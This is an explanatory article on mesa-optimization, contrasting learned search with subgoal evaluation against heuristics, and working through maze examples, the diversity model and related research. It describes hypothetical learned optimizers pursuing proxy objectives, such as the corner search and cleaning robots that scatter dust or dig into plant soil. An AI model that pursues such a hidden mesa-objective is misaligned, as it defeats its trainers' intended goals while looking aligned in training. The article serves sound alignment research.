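# Search with subgoal evaluation as a possible mechanism of mesa-optimization

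## Background: trained policies and objectives inside them

Mesa-optimization occurs when training a network to score well on a task produces one that performs its own search. While it runs, such a network compares possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective it represents internally. This objective emerges from training without anyone specifying it, and it may match the intended objective on every training example but differ from it in new situations. Researchers disagree about how often mesa-optimization happens, if it happens at all, and about what the inner process would look like. One candidate is search with subgoal evaluation, in which the network proposes steps, evaluates the intermediate states they would lead to, and revises its plan accordingly. The main alternative is that trained networks use heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of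 a situation to an action without predicting the action's consequences.

### How training selects a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given an input, say the pixels of a game screen, it multiplies and adds its way through a series of layers to an output, say a choice of button. The intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer are its activations. When the outputs are actions, the rule that the network computes is a policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes a policy as a function π from the agent's current state to an action, and gives the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward:

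$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0\right]$$

Here s₀ is the starting state, R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible random outcomes. Language models fit the same scheme with a different score, which in the first phase of training depends on the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next.

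The usual training method is gradient descent. Starting from random weights, it measures the score on a batch of examples, computes which direction of change in each weight would improve the score, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats these steps many times. The designers choose the score and the procedure, but they do not directly choose the policy that results. The score depends only on outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training example get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently. Training may still be more likely to produce one of the two for other reasons, such as a bias towards simple functions.

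### Equal scores, different computations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from conventional gradient descent. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it at every pixel produces the whole picture. The comparison is unusually clean because the picture shows the network's output for every input. The activity of each internal neuron also makes a picture. Internally, the evolved network keeps separate features of the image largely separate, while the other splits single features into disconnected pieces and tangles the pieces together. Sweeping a weight up and down is therefore far more likely to vary one recognisable aspect of the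 image in the evolved network than in the other.

Two quite different processes made those skulls, so the case leaves open whether a single training process can produce two different mechanisms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that it can. They trained language models to follow a series of reshufflings of three or five objects and give the order of the objects after each one. The trained models fell into two groups, even when the training runs differed only in the order of the data. Models in one group combine neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up through the layers. Models in the other group first compute whether the total number of two-object swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible final orders, and then work out the rest with a similar pairwise scheme. Both groups handled sequences of about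 the training length almost perfectly, though the pure pairwise models tended to finish training with slightly lower error and generally did better on longer sequences. The even-or-odd models combine a shortcut with a structured procedure, so a single network can use both a heuristic and an algorithm.

In a better-known example of the same kind, Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock face, learn one of two algorithms, which they named the clock and the pizza, depending on a detail of their architecture. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied the original networks' neurons in groups instead of one at a time, and found the same disc-shaped representation in both kinds of network. So researchers can also mistake one algorithm for two,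 and each claim that two networks compute differently needs its own evidence.

Hidden differences between models matter in practice because they show up when conditions change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that one of two models with identical behaviour may rely on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts, and that behavioural tests may not tell them apart until the second one fails in use.

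### What makes a system an optimizer

The vocabulary of mesa-optimization comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. On their definition, an optimizer is a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like) for those that do well by an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition has three parts, and each can be looked for separately in a trained network:

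1. *A space of options.* The system represents several candidates, such as moves or routes, of which it will carry out at most one.
2. *A search through it.* The system compares candidates, and what it finally does depends on the comparison.
3. *An explicitly represented objective.* Something inside the system scores the candidates, and a change to that something would change which candidate wins.

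A satellite navigation program has all three: the possible routes, an algorithm that compares them, and a stored measure such as travel time. A table listing the correct turn at every junction on the way to one fixed destination could guide a car along the same roads without any of the three. Some cases fall in between. A network might represent several future moves but choose its action by a rule that ignores them, which would satisfy the first condition but not the second. Or it might compare moves using hundreds of small rules, each suited to one type of position, so that it does a sort of search but has no single objective.

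Gradient descent is an optimizer by this test. Its options are settings of the weights, and its objective is the training score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and a trained network that meets the definition a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" intended as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not to a second agent inside it. They cite TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search over predicted states into the network, and suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar on its own.

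The definition is looser than it sounds. The paper acknowledges that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one. A footnote adds that the main worry is a system that pushes steadily towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that, so a network that fails the three-part test could still be worrying.

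### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

The base objective is the criterion by which the base optimizer selects networks; in reinforcement learning it is usually the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. After training, the base objective affects the network's outputs only through the weights that training produced. The inner alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, is to make the two objectives agree. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably beyond it.

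"Risks from Learned Optimization" adds a third notion, the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from an agent's actions) would recover. Only a mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective, but every system has a behavioural objective, even a brick. A brick's may be no more informative than "1 for doing what the brick in fact does, 0 for anything else".

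"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective that gives 1 for reaching something red yields the same scores on the training mazes, so those scores cannot distinguish the two objectives. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, competently navigate to the red objects, or fail to navigate competently to either.

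If the trained network goes to the red objects, its behavioural objective is "reach something red", but this does not establish that it has a mesa-objective. The network may search for routes and score them by whether they end at something red, or it may have learned a rule of turning towards red patches in view. In an open room, both produce the same path. If a wall is in the way, a network that plans will find a way round it, while one that follows the simple rule will run into it. However, a richer set of rules might also get the network round the wall. Behaviour in new situations therefore narrows the possibilities but does not always settle which computation produced it.

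### The bottle cap

A system's effects alone don't show whether it is an optimizer. One effects-based definition counts a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. The standard counterexample, which Hubinger and colleagues take from the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, is a bottle cap. It meets the definition for the goal of keeping water in the bottle, because without it the water would spill or evaporate. But the cap runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. It is the product of optimization by a designer, who searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water in.

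The effects test can also miss systems that do optimize, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In Frankfurt-style thought experiments about moral responsibility, a person does something of her own accord, but a hidden mechanism would have made her do it if she had wavered. A similar case can be built with a machine. A planning program steers a cart to an address, but a backup system would have taken the cart there if the program had been missing. Removing the planner makes no difference to the delivery, so by the effects test it was not optimizing for delivery, even though it searched for a route and followed the one it found.

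Internal structure matters in practice because systems that search and systems that don't behave differently when circumstances change. A bottle cap is useless on a bottle with a wider neck, whereas a system that searched for ways to keep water in would look for another stopper. A system that searches would also adapt in this way to pursue an objective nobody intended. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions directly from its mesa-objective, whereas the base objective affected them only through selection during training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect its behaviour in new conditions to serve the mesa-objective more robustly than the base objective.

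### Where the subgoal formulation comes from

The 2019 definition does not mention subgoals. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, links them to mesa-optimization. According to the post, models capable of search are relevant to mesa-optimization because search "requires iterative reasoning with subgoal evaluation". The post set out a plan to train small language-model-style networks on mazes and look for search inside the networks.

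The sentence replaced an earlier version, in which Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggested that search might make mesa-optimization more likely because a system exploring future states could find other objectives that seemed just as rewarding. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher whose work on redirecting maze-solving agents the post cites, found this unclear and asked what it meant for a system to identify "rewarding" objectives. He asked whether "the system" was the network, gradient descent, or the whole training process, whether the objectives were internally represented, and who desired the "desired" outcome. Ivanitskiy and colleagues replied that they had meant the network, and that a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained to find shortest paths might learn an objective that earns the same training score but fails to generalise. For example, if the target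 was always in the top right corner during training, the network might learn to go to that corner. They rewrote the paragraph and thanked Turner in a footnote.

Turner's questions are central because the first version conflated the base optimizer with the mesa-optimizer. The new wording is clearer about which process is at issue, but it does not answer his question about internal representation. Evaluating a subgoal means judging it by some standard, and the sentence does not specify the standard or whether the network represents it explicitly. "Requires" is also too strong. A program can search a small maze without evaluating any intermediate state by listing every complete route, measuring each one and taking the shortest. The formulation makes better sense as a hypothesis about how a network could search when there are too many complete plans to list.

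Ivanitskiy and colleagues use "search" to mean explicitly considering possible future steps when choosing the next one, and "heuristics" to mean learned shortcuts, such as memorised solutions to recurring patterns. They place some of their own hypotheses on a continuum between the two, and warn that a sophisticated internal search may be hard to distinguish from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes.

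### Probes and causal interventions

Most of the evidence about what happens inside a network comes from two kinds of tool. One is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. If a probe can predict a maze solver's later moves from the solver's activations at the first step, on mazes the probe has not seen, then those activations contain information about the later moves, though the network may not use it.

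A causal intervention changes the activations or weights and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In activation patching, for instance, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and measure how far the output shifts towards the first run's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts probing on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, association, and patching on the next, intervention.

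Probes and interventions can give very different results. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examined how language models pick up a task from a few examples in their prompt. Probes identified the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, yet replacing the activations at any single position in the text never made the model switch to another task. The model switched only when the activations at nearly all of the relevant positions were replaced together. A probe that finds future moves in a network's activations therefore supports the first part of the three-part definition, the space of options, but gives little evidence about whether a search uses them. An intervention at one position that changes nothing is also weak evidence against search, since the plan may be spread over many positions.

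## How search by subgoals works, and where an objective enters

A maze of twelve squares can show how a search by subgoals works. In the plan below, columns are lettered and rows are numbered as on a chessboard, so the start (S) is b2 and the exit (E) is d3. Each step goes one square up, down, left or right.

```
    +---+---+---+---+
  3 |             E |
    +   +---+---+---+
  2 |     S         |
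    +---+---+---+   +
  1 |               |
    +---+---+---+---+
      a   b   c   d
```

The maze is one winding corridor. Going left from the start leads up through the gap in column a and along the top row to the exit. Going right leads down through the gap in column d and along the bottom row to a dead end.

### Proposing, scoring and switching

A program that searches this maze keeps a list of squares it could continue from, each with a score. The score is the number of steps taken to reach the square plus an estimate of the steps left, and the program always continues from the square with the lowest score. A convenient estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the exit, ignoring walls. Walls can only make a route longer, so this estimate is never too high.

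From b2 the program can go right to c2, which scores 1 + 2 = 3, or left to a2, which scores 1 + 4 = 5. It continues from c2 to d2, which is directly below the exit and scores 2 + 1 = 3. d2 is now a subgoal, a square worth reaching only because the exit seems to be one step beyond it. But a wall above d2 leaves only the way down to d1, which scores 3 + 2 = 5, the same as a2. Suppose the program keeps to its current route when scores are tied. The next square, c1, scores 4 + 3 = 7. Any route to the exit through d2 therefore needs at least seven steps, while a2 still scores 5, so the program drops d2 and takes up a2. From there every step adds one to the steps taken and removes one from the estimate, so the score stays at 5 all the way to the exit. The program finds this route (left, up, right, right, right) before it makes any move in the maze.

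The procedure is called A\*, and its standard reference is Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). According to Saylor Academy's *Overview of A\* Search and Analysis of Performance*, A\* came out of work on Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions. Nilsson first proposed a method that used only the estimated distance to the goal, and Raphael suggested adding the distance already covered. With the estimate alone, the program here would follow the dead end for two more squares before turning to a2, because the estimates for c1 and b1 are no higher than the estimate for a2.

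The exit's position enters this program in only two places: the test for whether to stop, and the estimate. For a square in column x and row y, with a target in column x\* and row y\*, the score is

$$f(x,y) = g(x,y) + |x - x^*| + |y - y^*|$$

where g is the number of steps taken so far. The list of squares, the comparison and the switching are the same for any target. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, uses A\* to illustrate this separation between a search and its target. If a1 replaces d3 as the target, the same program finds the six-step route that goes right, down and back along the bottom row. The square d2, which it had just dropped, now lies on the only way there. A subgoal has no fixed worth in such a search, because its score depends on the target and changes with it.

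Nobody writes these formulas into a trained network, so if training produces a search, it must also produce the candidates, the scoring and the target, in whatever form the network's weights allow. *Searching for Search* says it is not known what form a target would take in a learned search or how it would guide the computation. The candidates might not look like squares either. Master chess players remember boards in chunks, such as a familiar group of pawns, and a network could likewise search over compressed descriptions that an observer would struggle to recognise.

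### Three policies with the same training score

Suppose that training uses only this maze, with the exit always in the top right corner, and rewards a network for reaching the exit quickly. At least three policies would earn the highest score:

- *The memorised route* outputs left, up, right, right, right, whatever maze it receives.
- *The exit search* reads the exit's position from its input and runs the loop above with that position as the target.
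- *The corner search* runs the same loop, but its target is the top right corner, wherever the exit may be.

All three make the same five moves, so the experimenter has to change the maze to tell them apart. In one test, the gap in the upper wall moves from column a to column d, which puts the exit three steps away. In another, the walls stay the same and the exit moves to a1, at the end of the former dead end. The last column of the table combines the two changes. A move into a wall leaves the network where it is.

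| Policy | Only the walls move | Only the exit moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | Hits a wall at a2 and ends at d2, one step short of the exit | Goes to the empty corner | Hits a wall at a2 and ends at d2 |
| Exit search | Reaches the exit in three steps | Reaches the exit in six steps | Reaches the exit in six steps |
| Corner search | Reaches the exit in three steps | Goes to the empty corner | Reaches the empty corner in three steps |

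Moving the walls distinguishes the heuristic, a memorised route, from the two searches, but not the searches from each other, because the exit is still in the corner. Moving the exit distinguishes the search for the exit from the search for the corner. Moving only the exit, though, would not show that the corner search is a search, because it makes exactly the same moves as the memorised route.

When both change, the corner search finds a new, shorter route to the wrong place. It works out its route from the walls in front of it but keeps the same target, so its skill at handling new walls helps it reach the corner. The memorised route led to the corner only because training had selected five moves that happened to end there in one layout. In another layout, the network cannot correct its course, so it fails. Hubinger and colleagues describe the dangerous combination as capabilities that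 generalise while the objective does not.

The ambiguity here comes from the training set, and a better one would remove it. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* gives the top right corner as an example of a misgeneralised goal, and describes a plan to train on mazes with randomly chosen start and target squares. A search that aims for the corner would score badly on those mazes. But designers can only vary the features they think of, and a more complex task has many more features that might coincide with the goal.

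Some heuristics do carry a wrong goal into new situations. Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated lunar lander whose landing pad is always red during training. A patch of ground counts as a landing pad if it lies between two flags, but the lander may instead learn three rules about thruster settings, for red ground to its left, to its right and directly below. Over a landscape with a red crater and a blue pad, it will steer competently into the crater without having compared any plans. The rules still work there because they respond at every moment to where the red ground is, and because nothing blocks the lander's path to it. If a ridge stood in the way, three such rules would probably not be enough. How badly a heuristic fails therefore depends on how much of the new situation it responds to. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) accordingly defines its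 subject without assuming that the network searches internally.

Barnett then imagines a much more capable agent built on the same plan. An outer set of rules classifies the agent's situation and calls one of many subroutines, which might, for example, compute the fastest route to Paris. If the outer rules misclassify the situation, the agent runs a powerful search on the wrong task, even though the search itself works correctly. Hubinger replied in the comments that this was still optimization, with an objective that switches between cases. He thought that capabilities robust enough to be a serious risk would still need optimization, but said he was quite uncertain. Barnett answered that one can always invent an objective that fits an agent's behaviour, and that inspection methods designed to find a single well-defined objective would fail on an agent like this.

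In both accounts, the agent's wide competence comes from a search, since a rule that picks the corner and passes it to a search that accepts any target is one way to build the corner search. The accounts still differ on where an inspector should look for the mistake. Hubinger expected a fixed switch to be fairly easy to read, and was more worried about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's own optimization.

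### How a search could acquire the wrong target

The corner search was an assumption, and it remains to ask how training could produce something like it. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

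The weights θ determine a mesa-objective, the mesa-objective determines a policy π, and training scores only the policy.

**A proxy as the target.** In the simplest route, which the maze illustrates, training builds a search whose target is something that coincided with the real goal. Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons why training might favour such a proxy. First, a network that aims for something easy to detect does not have to work out, each time it runs, what would serve the base objective. Their example is evolution, which gave humans a direct aversion to pain. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later. Second, there are many possible proxies, so some will probably be simpler to represent than the base objective. In the maze, a network that always aims for the corner needs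 no machinery for finding the exit. Third, gradient descent improves a network piece by piece. A piece that links the proxy to the base objective is of little use until the network can already pursue the proxy, so pursuit of the proxy may develop first.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. A mesa-optimizer has no use if it repeats the base optimizer's whole search, so its objective must make the problem smaller. Demski and Garrabrant expect such objectives to resemble good heuristics, which differ from the base objective and are easier to optimize. For example, if the base objective is to get pizza, the mesa-optimizer's objective may be to knead dough.

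These arguments describe tendencies but include no estimate of how often they occur. The training score also works against proxies, because a proxy lowers the score on every training example where it diverges from the goal. A proxy is therefore most likely to persist where it rarely diverges from the goal in the training data, or where the computation it saves outweighs the occasional loss in score.

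**A subgoal that becomes a goal.** In the search above, the program recomputes every square's score from the target. A network might save computation by storing some of these scores. The square c3 is next to the exit and scores 4 + 1 = 5. If the exit moves to a1, the recomputed score of c3 rises to 4 + 4 = 8, but a stored score would still be 5, so c3 would still look very good. A network that judged its plans by stored scores would be pursuing c3 for its own sake, although c3 was originally only a means of reaching the exit.

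When a means to the base objective becomes the mesa-objective, the result falls under what Hubinger and colleagues call *side-effect alignment*, in which pursuing the mesa-objective achieves the base objective as a side effect. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. In training, sweeping leaves the floor clean and earns a high score. Once in use, the robot may scatter the dust again so that it can keep sweeping.

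*Instrumental alignment* reverses cause and effect. The robot pursues the base objective because doing so advances its mesa-objective, which in this example is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so a clean floor is the robot's subgoal. In a house with a potted plant, the robot may find that it can get more dust from the soil. Both this robot and the previous one look like good cleaners to the people who trained them, although neither has a clean floor as its final objective.

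A subgoal pursued for its own sake also loses the limits that the main goal placed on it. *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of someone whose only goal in life is to bake a cake, and who goes out to buy cocoa powder for it. The baker would not mind if the oven melted after the cake was done, but if it melted during the shopping trip, the trip would be pointless. Buying cocoa for the cake therefore comes with unstated conditions, such as not breaking the eggs, spilling the milk or damaging the oven. A system that valued cocoa for its own sake would have no reason to respect these conditions. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about a house-building agent that sets up a subsystem to build stairs. The subsystem should value stairs only in the context of houses, so its goal should "point back"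 to the main one. But a subsystem that carried the entire goal of building the house would have to solve the whole problem again, which dividing the problem was meant to avoid.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a case in which a small error in the reward function leads to the worst possible result. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it occasionally reaches an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step, and from that state it can go on to a goal with a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state. The best policy is to move on at every opportunity. A slightly wrong reward function might instead give the intermediate state a reward of M/20 per step. If a full round takes a hundred steps on average, going round then earns roughly M/100 per step, while staying in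 the intermediate state earns M/20. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its true reward is −1 on every step, the lowest average possible.

Marklund and colleagues study reward functions, particularly those learned from human choices. People choose partly for later benefits, so a standard method of learning rewards can mistake a means for an end. Their example therefore shows a fault in the base objective and is not evidence that networks form mesa-objectives. But the same arithmetic applies to any objective that is maximised, including one inside a network. The effect occurs only when the agent can rarely reach the goal but can always stay in a state that serves as a means to it. In many tasks, treating a means as an end would do much less damage.

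Training also limits which subgoals can replace the goal. A network that valued c3 and stopped there would never reach the exit, and its score would fall. A subgoal can replace the goal without lowering the score only if reaching the subgoal is enough to achieve the goal, or if the network values the goal as well. Hubinger and colleagues describe an example of the first case. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else does, and the base objective rewards the light. A network that maximises button presses and a network that maximises light both press the button as often as they can. The training data do show that the light is what's rewarded, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training selects by behaviour, and the two networks behave identically.

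**A target that nothing can replace.** The corner search might be built in two ways. One version has a place for a target, and some other part of the network fills it with the corner. The other has no such place. For the exit at d3, with columns numbered from 1 to 4, the estimate of steps left simplifies to

$$(4 - x) + (3 - y) = 7 - x - y$$

A network could learn this expression directly. It would still generate squares, compare them and choose by score, but no separate part would represent "the corner", and no input could redirect it to a1. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* lists "failure to retarget" as one way a maze solver could become misaligned.

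A fixed target causes no problems as long as the intended goal stays the same. If the goal changes, a search with a fixed target needs retraining, whereas inserting the correct target in the right place would fix a retargetable search's behaviour and leave its skill intact. *Searching for Search* argues that a general-purpose search must take its target as an input, and that a search which breaks its task into subproblems needs this flexibility even if it only ever has one final goal. Experiments that try to replace the target can test whether real networks keep it separate from the search procedure.

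A weak search can hide any of these faults for a time, in which case better search makes the behaviour worse. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *suboptimality alignment* for a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training because of a defect in its reasoning. They imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It cleans until it learns that the dirt still exists. In a more realistic case, a robot might at first know only a simple way to achieve its objective, which its designers like, and after running for long enough discover a complicated way that they dislike.

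### Does search need subgoal evaluation?

Two ways to search a small maze without subgoal evaluation are listing every complete route and breadth-first search. Breadth-first search examines every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. It checks only whether each square is the exit and does not rank unfinished routes by how promising they are, yet it always finds a shortest route. It examines nine squares before it reaches the exit, compared with eight for the scored search.

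That saving of one square grows quickly with the size of the problem. If each step offers 30 options, there are 30¹⁰ possible ten-step plans, about 590 trillion. No network can check them all, so it needs a way to decide which to consider. Newell and Simon (1976) made this the centre of their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A system that can generate and test candidates will in principle find a solution if one is among them. When resources are limited, they argued, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next", so that solutions turn up early. Scoring intermediate states is one way to make those choices.

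Two decades earlier, Newell and Simon had made subgoals central to means-ends analysis, the method behind their General Problem Solver, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw. The method compares the present state with the goal, picks an action that would reduce the difference, and, if that action is not yet possible, makes the conditions for it the next subgoal. At b2 in the maze, the program needs to move up because the exit is one row higher. The only gap in the upper wall is in column a, so reaching a2 becomes the subgoal. The program never considers d2, although d2 is closer to the exit. Means-ends analysis finds this subgoal by working backwards from an obstacle, whereas A\* finds its subgoals by searching forwards and scoring the states it reaches.

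A search can also be guided by constraints, meaning conditions that every successful plan must meet, rather than by promising states. *Searching for Search* suggests that people often search over constraints. A chess player under threat may look for the threats first, because any good plan has to deal with them. The candidates in such a search are threats, not moves or positions, so a researcher who probed a network only for future positions might miss the search.

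Mazes without loops can be solved without comparing routes. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* mentions a recurrent network (one that applies the same layers repeatedly) that seems to solve mazes by repeatedly discarding every square with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the exit. On the twelve-square maze, this removes a1, then b1, c1, d1, d2 and c2, leaving only the route to the exit. The method also gives the right answer in every column of the table above, for both new walls and new exits. It is doubtful whether the method counts as optimization under the three-part definition, because it never represents two candidate routes or scores one against the other.

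## The case that training favours search

A network can solve some tasks without comparing any options, as the dead-end method for mazes shows, so anyone who expects training to produce search has to explain what search does better. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that search adapts to varied tasks more easily than heuristics do, and that it can describe a complicated policy briefly. A later argument, based on subgoals, is that a learned search will probably take its goal as an input.

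### Optimizing during training or afterwards

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, so choosing one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Good policies are rare, so finding one takes many bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the weights, or the trained network can supply them as it runs by comparing possible actions.

A network can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules learned in training, so it doesn't need to search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many networks of the time similarly had little need to search, since developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. But the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have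 to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. These games branch so quickly that most positions a player meets are new. A heuristic has to suit every position it will ever apply to, whereas a search only has to find a good move in the current position.

### The diversity model

A toy model in the same paper turns this reasoning into a formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right] \quad \text{subject to } f(x) \le P$$

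- *N* is the number of different instances of the task, such as different mazes. Each needs a completely different policy.
- *P* is the total optimization that training applies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimization that the network itself does, in bits, each time it faces an instance.
- *f(x)* is the part of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of *x* bits of search.
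- *x\** is the amount of search that gives the best result.

Whatever remains of P after building the search goes into tuning heuristics. The N instances share this remainder, because tuning that helps with one instance doesn't help with any other. The network applies all x bits of search to each instance. The expression in brackets is therefore the total optimization that each instance receives, and in the model, training settles on the x that maximizes it.

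Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 instances, the best x is 5. Building that much search takes 25 bits and leaves 9,975 for tuning, or 997.5 per instance. Adding the 5 bits from search brings the total to 1,002.5 per instance, barely more than the 1,000 that tuning alone would give. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone gives each instance only 10 bits. If training uses all 10,000 bits to build search instead, x is 100 and every instance gets 100 bits.

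| Instances (N) | Best x | Cost of building the search | Tuning per instance | Total with search | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Another bit of search is worth building as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training, because all N instances benefit from it. In this example, search starts to contribute more than tuning at about 116 instances, and from 200 onwards it uses the whole budget.

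The square is only an example. With any formula that does not depend on N, each instance's share of the tuning shrinks towards zero as N grows, while x does not. Training therefore eventually favours search, provided that P is large enough to build one. The result depends much more on two other assumptions.

One assumption is that the amount of optimization needed to build a search doesn't depend on the number of instances, N. Hubinger and colleagues argue that optimization is a general algorithm that looks alike in every environment, though they concede that the amount cannot be completely independent of N. The assumption is plausible for mazes, where walls block movement in the same way everywhere. But a search has to predict where its options lead, and if every instance had its own rules, training would have to teach prediction afresh for each. If building a search that supplies x bits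 of optimization took N times x² bits, the best x would be one half whether N was 10 or 1,000. The net gain from search would be a quarter of a bit in either case, so diversity would no longer favour search.

The other is that the instances have nothing in common. If 1,000 mazes fall into ten families, and one set of rules solves every maze in a family, training only has to tune ten policies. This is the first row of the table, where search adds 2.5 bits to 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague for this reason, since an environment can be uniform at one level of detail and varied at another. Chess games, for example, can all differ, yet advice about protecting the queen helps in most of them.

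Other simplifications affect the size of the result more than its direction. A network can do only so much computation each time it runs, which limits x. If x were limited to 20 bits, each of the 1,000 instances would get 29.6 bits instead of 100, still about three times as much as without search. In the model, a bit of search is also worth exactly as much as a bit of tuning. If it were worth half as much, search would still pull ahead, but it would need more instances to do so.

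### Experiments with many tasks

Small transformers show a similar effect of diversity, though not with search. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain moves among ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the network has to predict the next state. The network can either memorise the probabilities of every chain in the set and identify which chain produced the sequence, or count which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain.

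With few chains, the networks memorised. Above a threshold number of chains, they abruptly learned the general method, counting, and the training time this took did not depend on the number of chains. f(x) behaves the same way in the diversity model. Just above the threshold, however, the networks switched from counting to memorising with more training. The evidence suggests a second, higher threshold, above which a network can no longer reliably encode the chains and keeps the general method permanently.

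Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift from memorising to generalising in three other settings, including fitting straight-line relationships to noisy data. They explain it as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts the training data and how complex it is. Memorising usually predicts the training tasks better, but it becomes more complex with each task added, unlike a general rule. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, matched the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using their weights.

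These results support the claim that varied training leads to a general procedure. The claim that such a procedure compares options needs a separate argument, because a general procedure could just count what came next in a sequence, which involves no candidates to choose among.

### Short programs for complicated behaviour

The compression argument is meant to show that training favours search. Some tasks need very complicated behaviour, and training tends to favour simple networks. A search can produce complicated behaviour from a short description, because training only has to encode how to find good actions, not the actions themselves.

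Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a single long maze. If each junction offers two ways on, a list of the correct turns takes one bit per junction. A breadth-first search that reads the maze from its input takes about twenty lines of code, or about 5,000 bits as plain text, whatever the size of the maze. For a maze with a million junctions, the program is about 200 times shorter than the list. So a training process that strongly preferred short descriptions might produce a general maze solver from one maze. The diversity model gives almost no reason to expect that, because with a single instance and the figures used above, search adds a quarter of a bit to 10,000.

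How much search can compress a policy depends on the structure of the task. A classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the pressure towards search to be greatest in tasks with varied details but common high-level features.

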